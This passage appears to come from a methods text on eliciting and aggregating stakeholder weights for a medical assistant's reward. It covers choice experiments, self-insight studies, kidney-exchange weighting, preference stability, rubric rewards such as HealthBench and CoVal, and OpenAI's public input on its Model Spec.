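A discrete choice experiment collects such choices systematically. The evaluator writes a set of profiles, each combining different levels of the criteria, and asks people to pick the best of two or three at a time. Policy capturing is an older, related method in which each person rates profiles one by one and the evaluator fits a linear regression to the ratings. ("Policy" here means the rule behind a person's judgments, not the behaviour of a trained system.) Ratings contain more information than choices because they show how much better one profile is than another.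 But people use rating scales differently, and someone who never goes below 6 will get smaller coefficients than someone who uses the whole scale. Choices avoid that problem and are more like the comparisons used to train most reward models, so they suit the health assistant better.

### Designing the profiles

The assistant's real answers make poor profiles because their accuracy and safety tend to rise and fall together. The evaluator can break that link by deciding which levels appear together. With three levels for each of the three components there are 27 possible profiles and 351 pairs, far too many for anyone to judge, but nine profiles are enough to keep the components uncorrelated. Each cell below gives the brevity score for one profile:

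| | Safety 2 | Safety 6 | Safety 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 6 | 3 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Accuracy 7.5 | 5.5 | 8 | 3 |
| Accuracy 9 | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |

Every level of each component appears exactly once with every level of each other component. In 16 of the 36 pairs these profiles can form, one answer is at least as good as the other on all three components and better on at least one. Choices within those pairs provide no information about trade-offs, which leaves 20 useful pairs. Such a small set can't separate a component's own effect from an interaction between the other two. If the evaluator suspects that brevity matters less when safety is low, the design needs more profiles.

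Another approach is to randomise the options. In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), each participant imagined buying a house and made 14 choices, each among three hypothetical homes. The homes differed on six attributes, such as commute and mortgage, with five levels each, and software generated a different set of choices for every participant. In a similar study of school choice, *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer ruled out combinations that would look unreal, such as the lowest pass rate on state tests with the highest average score on a college admissions test. Each ban brings back a little correlation between attributes, so it is best to ban only impossible combinations. An answer that scores 9 for accuracy and 2 for safety looks odd but is possible if every statement in it is true but it leaves out a deadly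 drug interaction.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to show people scores or actual answers. Scores isolate the components being weighed, but "safety: 2" means little to a patient. Actual answers mean more, but they also differ in tone, layout and other features. A reasonable compromise is to write answers aimed at each score profile, run the component scorers on them, and use the measured scores to fit the weights.

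A few extra questions can show whether people are paying attention. One includes a dominated option, which is worse than the alternative on every criterion. Someone who chooses it may be clicking at random, but they may also have noticed a quality that isn't on the list, so it is worth asking them why. Another question repeats an earlier pair with the positions of the two answers swapped. People who change their choice on a close call should stay in the data, because removing them would make the remaining sample look more certain than stakeholders are. The evaluator should set the exclusion rule before seeing any weights.

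Fourteen choices are too few to estimate one person's weights reliably from those choices alone. Cash and Oppenheimer used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates everyone's weights together and uses the group's average to inform each person's estimate. This let them use about a dozen choices per person, when older studies often needed more than a hundred. However, the model pulls unusual people's estimates towards the average, most strongly when their choices contain little information. An evaluator who wants to detect a patient's rare priorities therefore needs to give that patient a longer questionnaire.

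### The panel's fitted weights

Suppose the invented panel of doctors and patients, still answering as one person, works through the useful pairs several times, and the logistic model gives coefficients of 0.90 per point of accuracy, 0.30 per point of safety and 0.12 per point of brevity. Multiplying by the reference ranges gives products that add up to 5.70:

| Component | Coefficient per point | Range | Product | Range-adjusted weight | Swing weight |
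|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 3 | 2.70 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Safety | 0.30 | 8 | 2.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Brevity | 0.12 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Cash and Oppenheimer calculate weights in essentially the same way. They take the difference in value between a person's favourite and least favourite level of each attribute, then divide each difference by the sum of all the differences.

The fitted weights are within 0.03 of the panel's swing weights. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods tend to err differently. Rounding to multiples of ten can distort swing weights but doesn't affect choices, and fatigue is more of a problem in a long series of choices.

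One point of accuracy is worth 0.90 / 0.12 = 7.5 points of brevity. Brevity varies by only 5 points among these answers, so no gain in brevity could make up for losing one point of accuracy. A developer who saw only the weights of 0.47 and 0.11 might not notice this.

The evaluator should also look for pairs that the fitted model predicts badly. For the careful answer with scores of 7, 9 and 6 and the dangerous one with 9, 2 and 8, the difference in value is −1.80 + 2.10 − 0.24 = 0.06, so the model predicts that the panel will choose the careful answer only slightly more than half the time. If the panel chose it 19 times out of 20, the weighted sum is leaving something out, most likely that the panel treats very low safety as a veto. A choice experiment can reveal this even if nobody on the panel mentions a veto.

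### Choosing each question from the last answer

A fixed questionnaire wastes questions. Once the panel has refused to give up one point of accuracy for four extra points of safety, there is little sense in offering it only two extra points for the same loss. Adaptive methods use each answer to choose the next question.

Suppose the evaluator wants to know how many points of safety are worth one point of accuracy and is sure the number is between 0 and 8. The evaluator first asks the panel to choose between one extra point of accuracy and four extra points of safety. The panel takes the safety, so the number is below 4. The evaluator then lowers the safety gain to two points, and the panel takes the accuracy, so the number is between 2 and 4. Each answer halves the interval, and five answers leave it a quarter of a point wide. Testing every quarter point between 0 and 8 would take 31 questions.

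If the panel answers the first question wrongly, this search rules out every rate below 4, and later answers can't correct the mistake. Repeating the early questions helps. It also helps to keep a probability for every possible rate, as Peschl and colleagues did with their weights, so that one surprising answer makes a rate less likely without ruling it out.

Metric elicitation applies the same idea to a whole system's errors. A metric is a formula that combines a system's successes and errors into one score, and the difficulty is deciding how much each type of error should count. In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) find these weights by showing a person the error counts of two classifiers and asking which classifier is better.

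Suppose the health assistant also sorts messages into urgent and non-urgent. For every 1,000 messages, version A misses 2 emergencies and raises 60 false alarms, while version B misses 6 emergencies and raises 20 false alarms. A doctor who prefers A accepts 40 more false alarms to avoid 4 missed emergencies, so she must think one missed emergency is worse than 10 false alarms. The next pair could test whether she also thinks it is worse than 20.

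Hiranandani and colleagues restrict the search to classifiers on the frontier, where reducing one type of error increases the other. If the person's metric is a weighted sum, their preference rises to a single peak along this frontier and then falls, so a form of binary search will find the peak. The peak's location determines the weights. Each doubling of the precision takes a fixed number of extra questions.

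This method is attractive for reward weights because it asks about consequences. A hospital manager may have no opinion on how much a point of safety is worth, but she can probably say whether four missed emergencies are worse than forty wasted visits. But people are often bad at judging rates, and the experiments in the 2019 paper used simulated answers, so they don't show how well people handle such questions.

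### Whether people know their own weights

When stated and fitted weights disagree, it may be because people don't know what drives their choices. Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review of research on judgment became a standard reference for this pessimistic view. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, accepted that the older literature had made stated weights look poor but argued that newer research hadn't confirmed this. They ran an experiment in which they knew the correct weights.

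To learn a set of weights, nine students in the first of two experiments estimated the prices of 100 diamonds from ratings for cut, colour, clarity and carat, and saw the true price after each estimate. The price rose by 200 for each point of cut, 50 for colour, 100 for clarity and 400 for carat, with some random noise added. The students then ranked the four attributes and weighted them with SMART. Across both experiments, with 17 people in total, prices calculated from the stated weights closely matched those calculated from the true weights.

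John and Edwards call this strong evidence that people are aware of their own thinking, but matching prices is an easy test. They calculate that a student who weighted all four attributes equally would have had a correlation of 0.73 with the true prices. Three of the nine students also stated weights that didn't fit how they had priced the last 50 diamonds. Correlated attributes make this kind of test even easier. John and Edwards criticise an earlier experiment by Schmitt because its attributes were so closely correlated that almost any weights would have produced similar scores.

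Another way to test fitted weights is to see whether people recognize them as their own. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) asked people to pick out the policy fitted to their own judgments from a set that included other people's, and many could. Recognition isn't always reliable, though. The 32 British family doctors in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* were no better at identifying the prescribing policies they had stated themselves than the policies fitted to their decisions. So if a doctor on the panel doesn't recognize her fitted weights, that alone doesn't show they are wrong.

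*A Comparison of Different Methods for the Elicitation of Attribute Weights* (Harte and Koele, 1995) compares self-reports and fitted models with process tracing, which records the information people use while they decide. For the health assistant, process tracing could show that a patient who says safety matters most never opens the list of side effects. That patient may be choosing on some other basis, or may trust the assistant to have checked them.

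In Cash and Oppenheimer's recent studies, participants who had made home-buying choices divided 100% among the six attributes according to how much they thought each had influenced their choices. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.54, and 0.53 when the same people came back a day or two later. In the school studies, the average correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, and in 16% to 21% of the choices the stated weights favoured a different school from the fitted ones. Parents of teenagers did no better than a general sample.

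Whether 0.54 is bad depends on the highest score anyone could get. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who knew their weights perfectly and always followed them, and the average correlation was still only 0.77 to 0.79, because 14 choices can't determine seven weights exactly. They conclude that real people fall well short of this ceiling, but part of the gap may come from careless choosing. Real participants who knew their weights perfectly but sometimes clicked on the wrong school would also score lower than the simulated people.

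An evaluator who quotes a correlation between stated and fitted weights has to say how they calculated it, because the method can affect the result. *Evaluating Metacognition in Subjective, Multi-attribute Choice*, Cash and Oppenheimer's poster on the home-buying experiment, reported correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. The published article reports 0.54 and 0.53, probably mainly because it first transforms the weights, which aren't independent of each other when they must add up to 100%.

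People's self-knowledge looks better when judged by how well their stated weights predict their choices. The weights fitted on the first day correctly predicted 93% of that day's choices, while the stated weights predicted 82%. For choices made a day or two later, the fitted weights predicted 84% and the stated weights 82%, so asking people worked almost as well as fitting a model. Most of the fitted weights' first-day advantage came from testing them on the same choices they were fitted to.

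Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes every test of self-insight as two attempts to recover a model, one from a person's judgments and one from their description of how they judge. A mismatch between the two models can come from a failure in either attempt, as well as from poor self-knowledge. People may not have used weights at all, for example if they considered only one attribute. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* allows for this by asking participants which method they used as well as how much weight they placed on each attribute.

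The health panel's choices show what its members respond to, including habits they might disown, while their stated weights are closer to what they would defend. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the weights fitted to those choices as the real ones and dismiss the stated weights. If the two sets had disagreed, the evaluator could have shown the panel a pair of answers that they rank differently and asked it to choose one and explain why.

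### Weights for a kidney exchange

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) put weights from a survey into a working algorithm. In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and often several sets tie. Freedman and colleagues wanted to use the public's priorities to break these ties.

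They first asked 100 people recruited online to name four facts about patients that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up most often, with 80 mentions in favour, though the instructions had used it as an example. Controllable health behaviour got 53 and general health 44. Dependents came fourth with only 18, so the researchers kept the top three.

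They then gave each attribute two levels: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight profiles and 28 pairs, and 289 new participants judged every pair. Half saw the two patients in reverse order on the screen, in case position affected their choices.

Freedman and colleagues used these 8,092 choices to fit a score for each profile with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing a patient is that patient's score divided by the sum of the two patients' scores. The young, healthy light drinker scored 1, the same patient with cancer in remission 0.24, and the old heavy drinker with cancer 0.003. Taking logarithms turns the scores into values that add up, like a reward. Averaged over the profiles, being 70 lowers the log score by about 2.4, heavy drinking by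 2.0 and cancer by 1.2, which gives weights of roughly 0.43, 0.36 and 0.22. These weights depend on the levels used in the survey; if the older patient had been 50, age would presumably have counted for less.

The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the solution of that size with the highest total score. Freedman and colleagues never let the scores reduce the number of transplants, because the survey hadn't asked anyone to compare two patients of one kind with three of another. Weights elicited on one type of trade-off don't necessarily apply to a different type.

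In simulations covering five years, the ordinary algorithm found a match for about 62% of patients whatever their profile. When it used the scores, it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Most of the change affected pairs whose blood types make them hard to match. Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers, from 1 down to 0.993, that kept the profiles in the same order, and the results were almost unchanged. This offers only limited reassurance about reward weights. The algorithm used the scores only to break ties, so their sizes mattered little, but a reward depends on the sizes of its weights every time it trades one component for another.

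Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange, because two levels per attribute are too crude and online workers may not represent the public. They also say that the people making the judgments should be able to get expert advice, for example on the prognosis for someone with skin cancer in remission, and that patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should take part in the process. The same objections would apply to a health assistant whose weights came from one quick online survey.

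### The same people over ten sessions

Freedman and colleagues questioned each person only once, as in the interviews about kidney allocation in the matching section. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues questioned the same people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants chose between kidney patients in 60 pairs. The same six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features changed so that people were less likely to notice the repetition. Two other pairs checked attention by including a patient who would lose years of life from the transplant. The researchers dropped any session in which a participant failed this check, and analysed the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who had given at least 300 answers.

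When an easy pair was repeated, people gave the same answer about 99% of the time. They changed their answers more often on controversial pairs, where participants disagreed with each other. Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers around 10–18% of the time on average in the paper's summary, but 10–15% in its discussion. The rate was 12–14% for the three controversial pairs in the larger study, where only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any repeated pair.

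This rate is how often people departed from their more common choice, so it understates how often their answers would differ between two sittings. Someone who picks patient A 86% of the time will give different answers on two random occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the larger study, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one pair. They changed their minds more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. The logistic model predicts this for someone whose weights stay the same, so changed answers on close calls don't prove that the weights changed.

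Better evidence comes from fitting a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable when each model has only 60 choices to learn from. To measure how much, Boerstler and colleagues ran the same procedure on artificial answers generated by a fixed rule, and those models agreed about 88% of the time. The gap suggests that people weigh things a little differently from day to day. Models of different people agreed on 73–75% of pairs, so people seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with other people. This comparison somewhat understates how consistent people are, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so had far more data.

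Ignoring variation between days mainly makes the confidence interval for a single fitted weight too narrow. Suppose the panel's safety weight of 0.42 has a standard error of 0.06 from one session, and the underlying weight varies between days with a standard deviation of 0.08. The usual 95% interval is 0.30 to 0.54. Including the variation between days raises the standard error to √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10, and the interval becomes 0.22 to 0.62.

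Asking four times as many questions on the same day would reduce the standard error only to about 0.085, because it wouldn't reduce the error from day-to-day variation. Spreading those questions over four days would reduce it to 0.05. Even two sessions on different days are much better than one, since a single session can't show how much the weight varies between days.

Averaging over many people also smooths out changes that are independent from person to person, but it won't remove an influence that everyone shares, such as a news story about a fatal overdose during the week of the survey.

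Unstable answers are a problem for adaptive questionnaires, which favor close calls because those narrow down the weights fastest. Boerstler and colleagues found that answers are least stable on close calls, so an adaptive questionnaire should repeat its most influential questions on another day. They also point out that someone who changes their answer may be indifferent between the two patients. Offering "about equal" as a third option would help to distinguish indifference from a change of mind.

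### Keeping validation choices out of training

Fitting stakeholder weights to the comparisons used to train the reward would test only whether the fitting software gives the same result twice. The learned weights came from those comparisons, so the two sets of weights would agree even if the raters had misread the instructions or picked answers at random.

Holding back some of the comparisons fixes the statistical part of this problem, because the reward no longer gets credit for fitting chance patterns. Such patterns accounted for much of the difference between 93% and 84% in Cash and Oppenheimer's study. But the held-back comparisons still reflect the same raters' quirks, such as preferring short answers when in a hurry. The gap between the panel's weight on brevity (0.11) and the learned weight (0.33) is visible only because the panel members were not the raters and answered different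 questions.

Validation needs new people as well as new choices, preferably with separately written instructions and answers that no rater saw during training. The component scorers can also leak information. If the panel's ratings helped to train the safety scorer, the panel is no longer an independent check on safety.

If new stakeholders disagree with the learned weights, asking the original raters some of the same questions can show whether the difference comes from the people or from how the training data was collected. The evaluator should report the original raters' answers separately.

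The validation choices also stop being an independent check once developers use them to adjust the weights. Suppose the developers see the panel's 0.11, lower the brevity weight, check it against the panel's choices again, and repeat until the two agree. That agreement is no more independent than agreement with the original comparisons, because the panel's choices have now trained the reward too. The simplest precaution is to divide the stakeholders at the start, use one group's choices to guide changes, and not look at the other group's choices until the weights are final.

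## Combining weights from many people

The last two sections treated the health assistant's panel as one person. Real doctors and patients disagree, so before averaging anything the evaluator has to decide who should answer which questions.

### Who can answer for what

The first section suggested that clinicians can judge the medical facts and patients can judge how much brevity should count. Patients can also say how much risk they would accept for a shorter answer, but only if someone explains the risk. So it makes sense for clinicians to describe both ends of each range and patients to judge how much the difference matters to them.

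Clinicians also have their own priorities. They may care about professional standards, or about the worried people an assistant sends to their clinics. These are legitimate reasons to give clinicians a say, but the evaluator should record the resulting weights as the clinicians' own, not as a guess at what patients want. Carers and emergency staff may also have a stake, even if they never use the assistant.

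Experts and ordinary users can want different things from the same assistant, as ARGO's rubrics for two rater populations suggested. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give some medical evidence in *ClinAlign*. They had three physicians judge 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions, after ordinary users had picked a favourite from each pair. The physicians matched the users' choices only 60–64% of the time.

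Physicians disagreed with each other almost as often as they disagreed with users. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. An evaluator who asked only experts would still have conflicting answers to combine.

### Averaging weights or rankings

Suppose the evaluator questions the health assistant's clinicians and patients separately and gets these range-adjusted weights, which are again invented:

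| | Accuracy | Safety | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Patients | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.225 |

Response X scores 9 for accuracy, 6 for safety and 4 for brevity. Response Y scores 7, 6 and 8. X is better on accuracy by 2 points out of a range of 3, and Y is better on brevity by 4 points out of a range of 5. They are equally safe, so X's advantage over Y is:

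- Clinicians: 0.60 × 2/3 − 0.05 × 4/5 = 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36
- Patients: 0.30 × 2/3 − 0.40 × 4/5 = 0.20 − 0.32 = −0.12
- Averaged weights: 0.45 × 2/3 − 0.225 × 4/5 = 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12

Clinicians prefer X, patients prefer Y, and the averaged weights give X the higher score. A reward with these weights would train the assistant to give patients the answer they like less, and someone who saw only the average wouldn't know that patients prefer Y.

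The average also depends on how many people from each group it includes. If patients make up a share p of the sample and everyone counts equally, X's advantage is 0.36 − 0.48p, which is negative when p is above 0.75. With 50 clinicians in the sample, X scores higher if there are 100 patients, but Y scores higher if there are 200. The evaluator should therefore decide how much each group counts, and why, before recruiting anyone.

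People who use the analytic hierarchy process often take a geometric mean instead, multiplying the weights and taking a root. For the two groups this gives 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16 after rescaling. Brevity falls from 0.225 to 0.16 because a very low weight from one group lowers the geometric mean sharply, and a zero from either group would make brevity's combined weight zero. Pape (2020), in *Value of Agreement in Decision Analysis*, notes that many case studies use the geometric mean but knows of no research validating it as an estimate of what a group would agree on.

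Averaging rankings instead of numerical weights keeps a person who gives extreme weights from getting extra influence, but it discards how strongly people feel. Clinicians put X first and patients put Y first, so X and Y both have an average position of 1.5, although the clinicians' preference is three times as large as the patients' on this scale.

Adding an irrelevant option can also change the average positions. Suppose response Z scores 8, 6 and 3, so it is worse than X on accuracy and brevity and no better on safety. Clinicians now rank the responses X, Z, Y, and patients rank them Y, X, Z. The average positions are 1.5 for X, 2 for Y and 2.5 for Z. Adding Z puts X ahead of Y, even though nobody would choose Z over X and nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

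### Discussion to agreement

Discussion can give people good reasons to change their weights. A patient might care more about accuracy after hearing what a wrong dose can do, and a doctor might care more about brevity after hearing that patients stop reading halfway. Pape similarly contrasts aggregation, which gives each person a set amount of influence, with discussion, which lets people learn from each other.

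However, people don't have equal influence in a discussion. Pape describes the social judgement scheme, a model with some experimental support in which people whose views are close to others' have more influence. If person k proposes the number v_k, their influence is proportional to

sum of exp(−|v_k − v_l|) over every other person l

Suppose two doctors propose 5 and 6 points out of 100 for brevity and a patient proposes 40. The mean is 17, but the model predicts that the group will settle on about 5.5, because the patient's proposal is so far from the others that she has almost no influence. Pape adds that the model doesn't suit groups where someone with an extreme view can show that they are right, has authority over the others, or is the recognised expert. A lone patient among doctors is unlikely to meet any of these conditions. Letting patients talk among themselves first would help,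 as would collecting everyone's weights privately before and after the discussion.

Showing the group an average can also end the discussion early. In a workshop that Pape observed at Britain's National Audit Office, participants saw the median of their individual scores and adopted it for 31 of 35 options, which he attributes to anchoring. Some of those agreements may have been genuine, since a median is often a reasonable compromise and there was no comparison group that worked without the medians. It still seems wise not to show the average until people have finished talking.

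### Keeping the groups apart

Developers don't always need to combine the weights. If the health assistant has information about who is asking, they can train it to give clinicians answers like X and patients answers like Y. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues worked with physicians to write 119 reusable principles for judging medical answers, some of which apply only to questions from professionals and others only to questions from laypeople.

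Separate weights work well when each answer goes to one person, but the assistant has to guess who that person is. People within each group also disagree. Someone with a new diagnosis may want much more detail than someone who has had the same disease for twenty years. And separate weights don't help with decisions that affect everyone, such as how readily the assistant sends people to a crowded emergency department.

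Another approach protects whichever group does worst. The evaluator calculates each response's value to each group, measured from the bottom of the reference ranges, and chooses the response whose lowest value is highest. The table adds a compromise, response W, which scores 8, 6 and 6.

| Response | Value to clinicians | Value to patients | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.785 | 0.530 | 0.658 | 0.530 |
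| Y | 0.425 | 0.650 | 0.538 | 0.425 |
| W | 0.605 | 0.590 | 0.598 | 0.590 |

If X and Y were the only options, this rule would choose X, as the average does, because patients would lose less from X than clinicians would from Y. So protecting the worst-served group doesn't always mean siding with the group whose preference loses under the average. With W available, the rule chooses W while the average still chooses X.

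No single set of weights could make W the winner. Its scores are exactly halfway between those of X and Y, so its weighted sum is always halfway between theirs. To train for answers like W, developers would have to calculate a reward with each group's weights and use the lower of the two.

The rule also assumes that 0.425 for a clinician is worse than 0.530 for a patient. Each group's scale runs from 0, for an answer at the bottom of every range, to 1, for an answer at the top, but the difference between the two may matter far more to a patient whose health is at stake. A small group with unusual weights could also control the result.

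Given the two groups' weights, a mixture of these rules seems sensible for the health assistant. The groups nearly agree on safety, at 0.35 and 0.30, so the developers could use a common safety weight, along with any veto both groups support. The groups disagree mostly about how much accuracy to give up for brevity, and the assistant could adjust that to suit the reader. Whatever rule the developers choose, they should keep a record of each group's weights.

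### Rubrics that put weights straight into the reward

Developers who have an agreed set of weights can build the reward from them directly, using a rubric with points. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have an AI judge decide whether a response meets each criterion, then calculate

reward = (w1·c1 + w2·c2 + ... + wk·ck) / (w1 + w2 + ... + wk)

Each c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The weight is the value of going from failing a criterion to meeting it, which is what swing weighting measures, so elicited weights can go into this formula without adjusting for range. There are then no learned weights to recover, and validation depends on who set the points and how.

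As in the *RVPO* experiment, no patient or doctor set the weights in Gunjal and colleagues' work. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The researchers then gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. They worded the pitfalls so that a response earned the points by avoiding the mistake.

The language model had also suggested numbers that imply quite different priorities. In a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient, using the right formula is Essential and earns 5 points. Failing to mention the danger of overcorrection is a Pitfall and loses 1 point. The pitfall counts a fifth as much as an essential criterion on the model's scale, but nine-tenths as much on the researchers' scale.

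A criterion's share of the reward can vary between prompts even when the scale is fixed, because the formula divides by the total for each prompt. An Essential criterion accounts for a third of the reward if there are two other Essential criteria, and a tenth if there are nine others. A rubric with many detailed accuracy criteria and one on safety will favour accuracy even if every criterion has the same weight.

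Gunjal and colleagues tested whether the importance labels helped. Models trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2% on a medical benchmark, models trained without the labels scored 38.8%, and models trained with only the Essential criteria scored 34.9%. The labels therefore seem to have mattered less than having enough criteria. The experiment didn't test whether the labels matched anyone's priorities.

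That benchmark was HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, report that it has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 physician-written criteria. They condensed the criteria for one kind of task, working with health data, into 29 general ones. An AI model picks the criteria relevant to each prompt, each worth one point. Models trained on this simpler reward scored about as well on the physicians' original criteria as models trained on those criteria.

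Picking the relevant criteria, instead of using all 29 every time, raised the score of one model, Qwen3-32B, from 0.279 to 0.416. Leaving out a criterion gives it a weight of zero, so the result shows that it matters which weights are zero, but not whether a relevant criterion should get three points or seven. The comparison with the physicians' rubrics can't show that either, because Yang and colleagues changed the criteria and the points together. They acknowledge that equal points ignore differences in severity.

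Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, build in a safety veto of the kind described in the matching section. S1 is the weighted share of the main criteria that a response meets, S2 is the number of bonus criteria it meets, and S3 is the number of safety violations:

reward = min(S1 + α·S2, 1 + β) − λ·S3

The constant α sets the size of a bonus, and β sets how far bonuses can raise the reward above 1. The penalty λ is at least 1 + β, the most a response can earn. With β = 0.2 and λ = 1.2, an otherwise perfect answer with one safety violation gets 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, no more than a harmless but useless answer. This veto works only if the violations are detected, and Geng and colleagues' best reward model detected 86.8% of them on their benchmark.

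The weights inside S1 have less support. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, wrote the rubrics using instructions and examples from medical experts. One criterion gives 0.08 for correctly stating that endurance sport is an established risk factor for certain irregular heart rhythms. Medical professionals checked batches of 500 rubrics for factual errors and omissions, and 96.4% passed. A doctor could easily pass a rubric on those grounds without considering whether 0.08 should have been 0.16.

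Physicians were more closely involved in ClinAlign. A language model drafted criteria for each pair of answers, one physician revised them, and another had to approve the result. The revisions seem to have improved the rubrics, since a small model trained on the revised versions scored 51.0% on HealthBench, compared with 46.9% for the drafts. But the drafting template includes only a description of each criterion, with no points, so the approval shows that two physicians agreed on what to check but doesn't show that they agreed on how much each item should count. The drafts also started from the majority choice of three physicians, so on 44.8% of pairs one physician's opinion had no effect on which answer the rubric was supposed to favour.

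### CoVal

In January 2026, OpenAI released *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of rubrics for which the public supplied both criteria and ratings. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each up to 20 prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses and then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A negative rating meant the response should avoid something, and a rating further from zero meant the participant cared more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which other participants didn't see. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

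The full version keeps all the usable criteria, including those that conflict. Each criterion that a response meets contributes

mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

Hitzig and colleagues add up these contributions and divide by the highest score a response could achieve on that prompt. Because of the fourth root, a criterion's weight grows slowly with the number of people who rate it. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that one person writes and rates 10 (10 × 1 = 10). One person with a strong preference can therefore affect the score as much as 16 people who care moderately about something else.

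The mean rating can also hide disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight others rate it −10, the mean is zero and the criterion has no effect on the score, as if nobody cared about it. Averaging hides both groups' views here, whereas with responses X and Y it hid only the patients' view.

The core version removes such conflicts. With the help of language models and human reviewers, Hitzig and colleagues reworded all the criteria as positive, merged duplicates, and kept up to four that were highly rated and compatible. A response's score is the share of these criteria it meets, so each has equal weight. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the core version leaves out both the full version's request for relevant Islamic context and its request to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it.

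Hitzig and colleagues then ran a follow-up on 140 of the prompts with 982 participants, 685 from the original study and 297 new. Each person ranked three responses to a prompt: the crowd's original favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. New responses were necessary because the original participants had written their criteria after seeing the old ones.

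People preferred the response with the higher score in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, for both versions of CoVal and both groups of participants. Hitzig and colleagues also built a crowd ranking for each prompt by averaging the positions people gave each response. The full version ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd ranking, and the core version 76%.

These two results are compatible because people disagree. If 62% of people preferred the same response in each pair, a score that was always higher for that response would match the majority every time but match only 62% of individual judgments. The 0.75 is therefore evidence that the scores predict the crowd's overall ranking, but it is only weak evidence of how well they serve people who disagree with the crowd.

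The near tie between 0.75 and 0.76 also doesn't show that the ratings are useless as weights. The core version used them to decide which criteria to keep, so it effectively gave the others a weight of zero. It also merged and reworded criteria, and any of these changes could have helped or hurt. A cleaner test would keep the same four criteria and compare equal weights with weights based on the ratings. Both might still predict about equally well, for reasons given in the next section.

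The choice of responses also made this a weak test of weights, because two of the three were rewrites of the third. A rewrite that meets an extra criterion and still meets all the old ones scores higher under any positive weights, like the one-sided pairs in the choice experiment. The follow-up does show that the criteria contain useful information about what people prefer, including people who had no part in writing them.

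Readable criteria also make it possible to test a disputed weight. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5-Thinking met all four core criteria and GPT-5-Chat met two. One criterion was to encourage the parent to express unconditional love. Hitzig and colleagues accept that some people might not want this as a norm. Without it, the scores are three out of three and two out of three, so the order of the models doesn't depend on it. The developers of the health assistant could run the same test on any criterion that clinicians and patients disagree about.

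### Public disagreement with OpenAI's Model Spec

A company can also ask the public for its views and keep the final decision. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise of this kind in August 2025, which used rankings of responses from the original study of about 1,000 people. OpenAI wanted to see how their preferences compared with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, which the participants hadn't read, and OpenAI compared the two sets of rankings.

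People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate how much people agree with the Spec itself, because the model had already learned from human preference data. Where the Spec is vague, the model may have filled the gaps with what people usually like.

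OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording, and kept the suggestions that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and wrote proposals, and a reasoning model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, for example, that people would want the assistant to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

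OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. Reviewers considered risks that participants hadn't been asked about, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI also says it is less likely to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, whatever the public thinks of them.

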